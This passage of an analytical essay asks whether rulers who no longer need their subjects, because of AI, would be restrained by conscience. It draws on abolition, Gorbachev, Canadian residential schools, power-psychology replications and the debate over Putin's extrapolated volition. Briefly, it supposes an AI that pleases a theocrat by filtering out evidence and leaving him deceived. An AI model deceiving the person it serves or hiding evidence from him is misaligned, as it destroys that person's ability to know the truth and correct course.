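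The movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Like the emperors, many of them feared divine punishment, which no earthly power could prevent. They believed that God would punish the whole country for slavery. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that they cared less about the equality of all people than about saving England's soul.

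The politicians had other reasons for supporting abolition. It was popular, and it seemed a safer concession to the public than letting more people vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the voters and often decided which party won. In 1833 Parliament received petitions against slavery with nearly 1.5 million signatures and abolished slavery in most of the empire that year.

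Moral restraint in Britain was real, but much of it came from voters, who could impose it on ministers. A ruler who didn't need those voters could have ignored the petitions.

In this case politicians' public reasons were sometimes more selfish than their private ones. Grenville's government presented its first partial ban on the slave trade, in 1806, as a way to weaken French colonies. When an opponent accused Grenville of using this as a disguise for abolition, he replied that he would welcome abolition but not the disguise.

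There was also a limit to what Britons would pay. From 1835 to 1846, tariffs that protected sugar grown by free workers cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then removed the protection, and slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba boomed. By the late 1840s, slavers were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. Yet in 1850 members of Parliament voted against withdrawing the naval patrols. A study by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that principled opposition to slavery was the main reason for supporting the patrols in such votes.

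Some governments also act on a principle to avoid looking like hypocrites. In 1816 a British fleet bombarded Algiers to end the enslavement of Christians there. *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind* attributes the attack to Britain's wish to answer moral criticism and appear consistent, and finds no material motive. A ruler whose critics can't hurt him might still dislike being called a hypocrite, but that dislike would give his people little protection.

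Kaufmann and Pape suspect that hardly any society cares enough about foreigners to make such a sacrifice for their sake alone. A secure ruler who thinks of his own subjects as strangers may also be unwilling to make sacrifices for them.

### Gorbachev and the collapse of 1989

In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall one after another, although he had several hundred thousand soldiers in the region. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to prevent much smaller losses.

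The private record supports the idea that Gorbachev had ruled out force. In *The Logic of 1989*, Savranskaya finds no sign in the documents or memoirs that anyone in the leadership ever proposed using it in the Soviet bloc, although aides repeatedly warned him that the bloc might collapse. One of those aides, Anatoly Chernyaev, wrote in private notes published by the Wilson Center that the end of socialism as a world system was perhaps "inevitable and good".

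But Gorbachev also had practical reasons. In July 1986 he told his colleagues that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would no longer work. A memo from February 1989 rejected those methods on principle and because the consequences would be unacceptable. Another, from a research institute, warned that an invasion would end his reforms at home and destroy Western trust, without saving the regimes. Savranskaya thinks letting Eastern Europe go was probably the most rational policy available.

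These consequences looked unacceptable partly because Gorbachev hoped to reform the Soviet Union and bring it into a "common European home", and an invasion would have ruined both plans. A ruler who wanted only to keep an empire would have lost much less by invading. Gorbachev's values therefore affected his calculation of self-interest, so the evidence may not show whether he acted from principle or from interest.

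His government did use force inside the Soviet Union. Soldiers killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than 130 in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. Gorbachev denied ordering the Vilnius attack, but he had declared a state of emergency in Baku. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Dialogue* show that the leadership spent a great deal of time on how to save the core of what Gorbachev called a "socialist empire". He was evidently more willing to risk bloodshed for that core than for Poland or East Germany. Still, he never tried to hold the Soviet Union together by killing on the scale of earlier Soviet rulers, and he lost his job when it broke up.

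Of the three cases, Gorbachev's comes closest to a single powerful person holding back on principle. But he still depended on others, because the Soviet economy was failing and he wanted Western trade and credit.

### Whom a ruler has to convince

Rulers who don't hold themselves to any moral standard may still want other people to think they do. Gerschewski (2013) argues in *The three pillars of stability* that some dictatorships last because they use repression, co-optation (winning over potential rivals with money or jobs) and *legitimation* (persuading people that the ruler has a right to rule). Gerschewski's later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, matches each to a different threat. Rulers repress the opposition, co-opt the elite and use legitimation to control ordinary citizens.

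Legitimation can restrain a ruler if his claim to rule depends on treating people well. A dynasty that claims Heaven's favour because it feeds the hungry could lose legitimacy in a famine. But a regime that claims the right to rule because it protects the nation from traitors may gain support by accusing more people of treason. The effect of legitimation is also hard to measure, because people under surveillance censor their answers to surveys (The Loop, *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying*).

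Machines would reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade. Hume argued that even a sultan had to keep the good opinion of his guards, but a ruler with an army of drones would have no soldiers to win over. If the citizens couldn't threaten him either, he would have no practical reason to care what they thought.

The ruler might still have to convince a few insiders, but it is much easier to fill a small group with people who have no scruples. Suppose one person in five would refuse to take part in a massacre. A group of ten helpers picked at random would have about an 11% chance of containing no refusers. For a group of a hundred, the chance would be practically zero. Rulers choose their helpers deliberately, so their odds could be considerably better.

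An AI that was able to refuse orders would also need convincing, unless the ruler retrained or deceived it.

The remaining possible restraint is the ruler's own conscience. Most people want to believe that they are good, and a ruler who can't be overthrown may want this just as much. But he can believe it while treating people cruelly if he decides that they deserve it, or that he is hurting them for their own good.

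### Care without a say

*Paternalism* is the belief that a ruler owes people care but not a say in how they live. A ruler can hold this belief without needing the people, and it can do a lot of good. Qing officials, for example, gave peasants no vote but kept many of them alive through bad harvests.

The British abolitionists were paternalists too. They recognised Africans as God's children but had little respect for African cultures, and they wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers. Similar beliefs helped justify some of the worst institutions governments have set up for children's supposed benefit.

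Canada's government paid for residential schools for Indigenous children from the 1880s until the 1990s, and churches ran them for most of that time. About 150,000 children attended. The schools were supposed to educate the children and prepare them for a modern economy. Teachers punished children for speaking their own languages, and many staff beat or sexually abused them. Parents who kept their children at home risked fines or prison.

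The government also ran the schools cheaply. In 1907 its own medical inspector, Peter Bryce, reported that about a quarter of the pupils in his survey of 15 schools had died, mostly of tuberculosis. He asked for better ventilation and medical care, but officials thought his proposals too expensive and ignored most of them. In 1920 Parliament made it easier to force children to attend. Researchers have since identified more than 4,000 children who died in the schools or soon after leaving.

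Paternalist policies, like generous ones, can conceal selfish motives. The Canadian government had promised land and services to people it recognised as Indians, so it would save money if their descendants stopped counting as Indians. The official in charge said in 1920 that he wanted to continue the policy until all of them had been absorbed into the general population. But some teachers and missionaries sincerely thought they were helping, which made them harder to stop.

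Paternalism was dangerous here because the people receiving care couldn't refuse it or dismiss those who provided it. Many parents would have taken their children home if they could have. Subjects of a fully independent ruler would be in the same position. A well-meaning ruler with AI could supervise every family much more closely than any school inspector could, and might never learn that families hated it because they would be afraid to tell him.

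### When care becomes cheap

One optimistic argument is that even very weak kindness would be enough for rulers to look after their people. Suppose it takes 20% of a country's output to keep everyone alive and reasonably healthy. If machines made the economy a hundred times larger and the cost of looking after people stayed the same, it would fall to 0.2% of output. Most people would give up 0.2% of a fortune to prevent a famine, so a ruler would need very little conscience to do the same.

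The arithmetic is right, and it makes neglect harder to explain as mere stinginess. But how long the growth takes also matters. The table shows how much the economy would have to grow for a ruler who gives only a fixed share of output to cover the cost. In the column headings, 3% is roughly how fast a healthy economy grows today, and 30% would be an explosive boom.

| Share of output the ruler would give | Growth needed | Years at 3% a year | Years at 30% a year |
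|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 times | 47 | 5 |
| 1% | 20 times | 101 | 11 |
| 0.33% | 61 times | 139 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 200 times | 179 | 20 |

The third row uses the share of income that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. A ruler who cared about his subjects as much as rich countries care about poor foreigners would therefore eventually give enough to look after everyone, but many people could die before the economy had grown enough for that. If machines took most people's jobs when output had only doubled, looking after everyone would still cost 10% of output.

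The argument also assumes that the cost of keeping people alive stays fixed. Food and medicine might well get cheaper, but people also take up land and use energy that a machine economy might otherwise use. If a field became a hundred times more valuable as a site for a data centre, leaving a farmer on it would cost the ruler a hundred times more. Suppose half of the original 20% pays for land and energy, and their price rises as fast as output. After hundredfold growth, care would still cost about 10.1% of output rather than 0.2%. Rulers could reduce this by housing people in dense cities on poor land, which might keep them alive but would give farmers a poor life.

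A more basic objection is that some rulers place no value on other people's lives. They won't pay for care however cheap it becomes, as Equatorial Guinea's missing clinics suggest. A ruler who believes certain people should disappear would pay to get rid of them, and growth would make that cheaper too.

Cheap care also says nothing about freedom. Keeping ten million people alive in prison might cost as little as keeping them alive outside it.

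### Does power make people callous?

The optimistic argument would be even weaker if power destroyed what little concern rulers started with. Psychologists have tried to test whether it does, but their results have not held up well.

In the best-known study, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some participants to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. They then asked everyone to draw a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants were less inclined to see things from another person's position. In a further experiment, participants who felt powerful were worse at recognising other people's emotions.

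*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the E test. Only one of its samples leaned in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 would mean that power made no difference. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) also tested whether power makes people worse at taking another's perspective, and an online atlas of replications records that attempt as a failure (FORRT, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*). The atlas lists another failure from 2025, a study of concern for others in which 265 people put in a powerful or powerless frame of mind showed no significant difference (FORRT, *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*).

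*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others, though the effect varied with whether other people could see the behaviour. In some experiments, power increased kindness. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports that people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to help others at the expense of their own reputation.

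Some researchers still think power erodes compassion. *On power and its corrupting effects* reviews evidence for this, including brain studies in which powerful people's brains responded less when they watched someone else act. But a review that collects supportive studies can't make up for a central experiment that fails when other researchers repeat it.

The experiments give little reason to believe that feeling powerful for a few minutes makes an ordinary person callous. They can't show what thirty years of flattery and obedience would do to a dictator. The participants also hadn't fought their way to the top of a violent regime, which a kind person might never have managed. Dictators may be callous mainly because callous people are more likely to become dictators, and AI wouldn't obviously change that.

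### The next ruler

Even if a ruler is kind, he will eventually die or lose power. The Qing granaries depended a good deal on who was emperor. The Yongzheng emperor pushed hard to expand them, his son the Qianlong emperor continued the policy but later began to doubt it, and the Jiaqing emperor retreated from it. All three had inherited much the same Confucian teaching about feeding the people.

If each new ruler has a 90% chance of caring enough to keep everyone alive, the chance that ten in a row will all care enough is only about 35%. Succession can also help, as when Stalin's death led to the release of more than a million prisoners, but a kind successor can't bring back people who starved under the previous ruler.

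A kind ruler might try to solve this by training the AI that runs the country to keep feeding people even if later rulers ordered it to stop. That would work only if his successors couldn't retrain the AI, and a cruel ruler could bind his successors in the same way.

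## Weighing neglect against deliberate cruelty

A secure ruler with no concern for his people could ignore them or deliberately hurt them. Neglect seems more likely, because it takes no effort or motive. But a cruel ruler might cause far more suffering than an indifferent one.

### The case that neglect would do more harm

Rulers committed much of their past cruelty to get something, as in Leopold's Congo, or to protect themselves, as in Guatemala. A ruler without those needs and fears would gain nothing from such cruelty.

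Unlike deliberate cruelty, neglect would still have a cause, because people would be using land, water and energy that the ruler might want for his machines. At $300 a tonne, a hectare of wheat that yields three tonnes brings in about $900 a year. A hectare of solar panels might produce around $40,000 of electricity a year, which is far more than the wheat brings in, even after paying for the panels. Today a company that wants the field has to buy or rent it. A ruler who answered to nobody could take it even if he felt no hatred for the farmer.

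Only an enormous machine economy would use up the land, though. On the same rough figures, solar panels on about 0.3% of the world's land could generate all the electricity the world now uses. Demand would have to grow about 300-fold before panels covered nearly all the land. That would take 190 years at 3% growth a year, but only 22 years at 30%. Under slow growth, a ruler could build in deserts for generations, although some places would run short of water much sooner.

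The fear of neglect also comes up in the comments on Habryka's *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), a forum essay about what dictators would want if they were wiser. One commenter worries less about a sadistic ruler than about one who is indifferent to some group of people. Such a ruler could be an ordinary person. Most people care a lot about a few others and hardly at all about the rest, and he would only have to stay that way after gaining absolute power.

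Habryka replies that a ruler who doesn't care about a certain kind of person would have no reason to create any. That might reassure someone thinking about the distant future, when a ruler could perhaps decide which beings exist. But it offers no reassurance to 50 million people who already exist, because by the same reasoning a ruler who doesn't care about them would have no reason to keep them alive.

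Another commenter expects that Putin would keep ethnic Russians alive, because he probably cares about them slightly, and slight concern is enough once keeping people alive takes few resources. The commenter wouldn't say this of every world leader. The argument also gives little reassurance to a minority that the ruler doesn't regard as his own people.

### The argument that technology leaves only intended harm

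Althaus and colleagues, whose count of atrocities attributed most of the deaths to fanatics, expect deliberate harm to become the main kind. The argument in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* runs roughly as follows:

1. Most suffering today comes from things that nobody wants, such as disease, hunger and accidents.
2. Technology helps people get rid of what they don't want. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800.
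3. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could control almost everything that happens to its members.
4. Most of the harm that remained would therefore be harm that somebody powerful wanted.

The second step works only if those who control the technology want to help the victims. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them small children, even though hardly anybody wants this and a treated bed net costs a few dollars. An indifferent ruler could own a cure for every disease and use it only in his own hospital. So the argument is convincing for a ruler who cares a little, but much weaker for one who doesn't care at all.

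The argument also concerns the very long run. Althaus and colleagues accept that natural and accidental harms still dominate. Even if they are right about the distant future, neglect could cause most of the harm in the first decades after a ruler stopped needing his people.

Writers on the long-term future call harm *agential* if someone wants the suffering itself, *incidental* if it is a side effect of something else, and *natural* if nobody causes it. A ruler who leaves villages without water by diverting a river to cool a data centre causes incidental harm. If he ignores an epidemic, he lets natural harm continue. Both are neglect, but if he cuts off the water because he wants the villagers to suffer, the harm is agential.

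One way to tell neglect from deliberate cruelty is to ask how the ruler would respond to free help. Suppose a foreign charity offered to pipe water to the villages at its own expense. An indifferent ruler would have no reason to refuse, but a cruel one would turn the charity away because he wanted the villagers to suffer. Outsiders can therefore end incidental suffering fairly cheaply, as long as they know about it and care enough to pay. No payment would persuade a ruler who wanted the suffering more than anything they could offer.

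Still, incidental harm can be enormous, and technology can increase it. Factory farming is the clearest case, killing hundreds of billions of animals a year by Althaus and colleagues' figures. Farmers want to produce meat cheaply and gain nothing from the animals' pain, but modern methods let them keep far more animals in worse conditions. Habryka thinks technology will eventually solve this problem too, because the most efficient "cow" would be a mass of muscle and fat cells with no mind. Even if he is right, animals could suffer for a century or more before that happens.

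A ruler who didn't need his people's work could also have reason to harm them deliberately without being a sadist, because they could still be useful as hostages. If foreign governments cared about his people more than he did, he could threaten to hurt his people unless those governments sent him chips or recognised his borders. The threat would work only because the harm was so bad, which would give him a reason to make it worse.

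### How many people want others to suffer forever?

In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries most about bad wishes that come from malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, or from fanatical ideologies. He and his colleagues looked for such wishes among the general public by asking people about eternal punishment.

They surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed only 1,084 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or badly contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved unbearable pain forever.

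Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

Participants counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of the world's people deserve this. The table gives the share who met all three conditions.

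| Statement | United States, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of all participants said that at least 1% of humanity (more than 80 million people) deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more.

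These figures are too uncertain to measure how many people hold such views. The survey had 1,084 participants, an average of about 180 per country, so a result of 12% in one country would have a margin of error of around 5 points even if the sample were random. The participants weren't randomly chosen, though. They took the survey for money, and some recruitment sites attract unusual people. For example, 39% of the Americans from one site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those from another.

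Pakistan's results are the least reliable. Only 13% of the people surveyed there passed the checks, and even they were inconsistent. About half of them agreed that we should create hell, but only a quarter both agreed and chose "Forever", and under 11% met all three conditions. Some may have thought of hell as a deterrent that would rarely have to hold anyone. Others may have rushed, and Althaus and colleagues suspect that hurried participants read the question as little more than whether evil people are good or bad.

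People also give up nothing by condemning imaginary villains in a survey. Althaus and colleagues reasonably reply that a person with a powerful and obedient AI might need only to state a wish for the AI to carry it out. But a ruler would be deciding about real people, and he could change his mind after seeing the result.

The statements are about evil people, so they measure a desire for punishment more than a taste for hurting others. Support for creating hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match) and somewhat more strongly with several signs of fanaticism (up to 0.37). The danger to a ruler's subjects would depend on whom he considered evil. If he considered 1% of a country of 50 million evil, he would have 500,000 victims and could believe he was doing justice.

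### What would a dictator want if nothing threatened him?

The title of Habryka's essay refers to *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, a term from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It means, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, had longer to think and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. (Strictly, "coherent" refers to combining the wishes of many people, so a single ruler has only an extrapolated volition, but the debate uses "CEV" for both.)

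Habryka argues that dictators do terrible things mainly because they have to. He cites *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book by two of the political scientists who developed selectorate theory. A leader with a small winning coalition must buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever his personal tastes. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin has friends and shares most people's sense of beauty. Habryka expects that if nobody could overthrow him, these ordinary preferences would shape the future far more than cruelty would.

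Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are. Every country vilifies its rivals' leaders, and they can't all be monsters. Reaching the top takes competence above all, so he thinks the process selects only slightly for wickedness. He puts the chance that Putin actively wants people to be tortured at about 3%.

The replies were mostly critical, and in May 2026 another essay on the same forum argued that many individual CEVs are probably quite bad. Several commenters pointed out that some people enjoy domination itself. Such a person wants others to fear him, and admiration from happy subjects wouldn't be a substitute. One commenter described acquaintances who had won scholarships for their "leadership potential" and bragged about crushing other people's wills. That is only an anecdote, but people who bully others with nothing to gain from it are familiar.

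Habryka had said that a dictator who hated a man called Bob might have Bob tortured forever, but would hardly go to the trouble of making copies of Bob to torture as well. Another commenter thought this misunderstood obsessive hatred, because however much Bob suffers, the hater is furious that he isn't suffering more. Habryka answered that this sounds like a malfunction that a wiser person would want to fix. The commenter replied that a hater would see that fixing it would let Bob off, and would make sure it never happened.

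The disagreement about selection depends on how many people are cruel in this sense and how much more likely they are than others to reach the top, and nobody knows either number. If 2% of people are cruel and they are five times as likely to reach the top, about 9% of rulers would be cruel. One commenter argued that the relevant skill can't be separated from the character, since Stalin's paranoia kept rivals from plotting against him. Another suspected that a dictator who first adopts ruthless habits to survive comes to value them.

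A commenter also claimed that Stalin and North Korea's Kim family became more brutal once nobody could check them. Stalin's record is mixed. After victory in 1945 he was probably safer than ever, and his government executed far fewer people than it had in 1937 and 1938. It abolished the death penalty in 1947 and restored it in 1950. But his labour camps and colonies held the most prisoners, around 2.5 million, in his last years.

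Habryka's account fits violence like the Guatemalan army's, which faded as the threat did, but it fits ideological cruelty badly. He says that rulers can't have the fanatical dedication needed to fill the future with suffering, because people with such damaged minds couldn't stay in power. But Hitler ruled Germany for 12 years and Pol Pot ruled Cambodia for almost four. Both lost power because foreign armies defeated them, and by then millions were dead. Fanaticism may well shorten a regime's life, but a ruler with enough AI could survive mistakes that would have destroyed Hitler.

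Habryka also answers a different question from the one that matters to a ruler's subjects. He compares a universe shaped by Putin's wishes with one that is empty or run by an AI with inhuman values. He grants that a dictator might torture thousands of enemies forever, but still counts the outcome as good if vast numbers of other people flourish. Those enemies would be people alive today, such as dissidents and minorities.

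### Why a ruler's actual choices could be worse than his wiser wishes

Even if every dictator's idealised wishes were kind, an obedient AI would carry out the wishes he has now. Habryka agrees that if a man like Putin gained such power, the result would probably be much dumber than his CEV. The essay assumes that he would have trustworthy AI advice and eventually use it to become wiser. Several commenters doubt that he would use it to examine his values, which people rarely enjoy doing. He could make himself far cleverer just to get what he already wanted.

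The order in which a ruler gives his AI instructions could matter too. Suppose he believes a minority has poisoned his country's wells. If he first asks the AI to investigate, he may learn that the wells are clean. If he first orders it to protect him from enemy lies, it may filter out the evidence that would have changed his mind.

Althaus and colleagues argue that reflection might not help a fanatic. A person who thinks that a holy book contains the whole truth sees no need for more evidence, and the better self he hopes to become may be more devout and less forgiving. They imagine a theocrat in 2040 who has had thousands tortured and executed. To correct his beliefs, an AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to please him might spare him this by leaving him in ignorance and reshaping the world to match his beliefs.

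They also discuss a hopeful idea from Yudkowsky's paper. Building a superintelligence that does what its makers want might take so much intellectual humility that a terrorist group able to do it would no longer want to impose its commands on everybody. They object that the group could steal the technology instead, and that a head of state could buy it.

If a ruler does reflect, he may take decades to become wiser, which would not help the people he starves or imprisons in the meantime.

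### Putting numbers on the comparison

In a hypothetical group of 100 secure rulers who don't care about their people, 90 are indifferent and ten are cruel. If each indifferent ruler does one unit of harm, the 90 of them do 90 units. The ten cruel rulers do more harm in total if each does more than nine.

In general, if a share *s* of these rulers is cruel, a cruel ruler has to do more than

(1 − s)/s

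times as much harm as an indifferent one.

| Share of uncaring rulers who are cruel | How many times more harm each cruel ruler must do |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

The 3% row uses Habryka's guess about Putin, and 25% is the highest figure in the table of survey results. Neither is an estimate of the share of uncaring rulers who would be cruel. Nobody knows that share, but the range between the two figures shows how much the answer depends on it.

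(A cruel ruler would probably neglect everyone he wasn't tormenting. If all 100 rulers neglect their people equally, then deliberate cruelty does more harm than neglect only when each cruel ruler adds more than ten times the harm of neglect.)

The harm a ruler does depends on how many people suffer, how badly and for how long. Suppose that, of 100 rulers with 50 million subjects each, 90 are indifferent and ten are cruel. Under each indifferent ruler, 20 million people go hungry for ten years. If a year of hunger counts as 1 unit of harm, that makes 200 million units. Each cruel ruler keeps 100,000 people in torture prisons for 30 years. If a year there counts as 20 units, that makes 60 million. On these invented figures, the indifferent rulers together do 30 times as much harm as the cruel ones.

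To close that gap, the cruel rulers would have to do 30 times as much harm. The table shows how far each factor would have to rise on its own.

| Factor | Starting figure | Figure at which cruelty draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of each cruel ruler | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Years of suffering | 30 | 900 |
| Severity, with hunger as 1 | 20 | 600 |

If all three rose together, each would only have to increase about threefold.

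Three million victims out of 50 million people is 6%, a much smaller share than died under the Khmer Rouge. A ruler with AI would also need fewer guards per prisoner, so he could hold more people.

The same victims could suffer for nine hundred years only if medicine kept them alive that long, but a regime can replace its victims. North Korea has imprisoned people's relatives along with them, and some prisoners were born in the camps. If an AI police force kept such a system running after its founder died, the prisoners' children would become prisoners too, generation after generation.

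An indifferent ruler doesn't try to keep anyone suffering. People who starve die within months, and survivors may recover if he leaves them some land. A cruel ruler, by contrast, has a reason to keep his victims alive. But chronic poverty can also last for generations. If the hunger in the example lasted 300 years instead of ten, cruelty would have to increase 900 times to match it.

Severity is the hardest factor to judge, because nobody knows how to compare a year of torture with a year of hunger. Habryka compares a world with a few tortured people among vast numbers of happy ones to an almost entirely happy life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. A commenter replied that this comparison assumes that years of torture are only many short moments added together and that one person's happiness can make up for another's agony. Someone who rejects those assumptions might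 consider a single endless torture worse than any amount of hunger, which would make the arithmetic above irrelevant.

The answer is different if we count only deaths. The ten cruel rulers can't kill more than all of their subjects, so the 90 indifferent rulers would cause more deaths if each let more than a ninth of his subjects die.

That limit wouldn't apply to rulers who could create victims. If computer programs could suffer, a cruel ruler could copy one a billion times, but an indifferent ruler might also run billions of them to do his work without asking whether they suffered. Habryka thinks that programs designed purely for a task wouldn't have the capacity to suffer, since suffering evolved for other purposes. Nobody knows whether that is right, so the possibility of unlimited victims doesn't clearly make cruelty the greater danger.

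The averages also don't show how much of the harm could depend on one man. Suppose nine of the ten cruel rulers behave as in the example, but the tenth holds 3 million people in his prisons at any time, and his regime lasts 300 years. He alone does 18 billion units of harm, as much as all 90 indifferent rulers combined.
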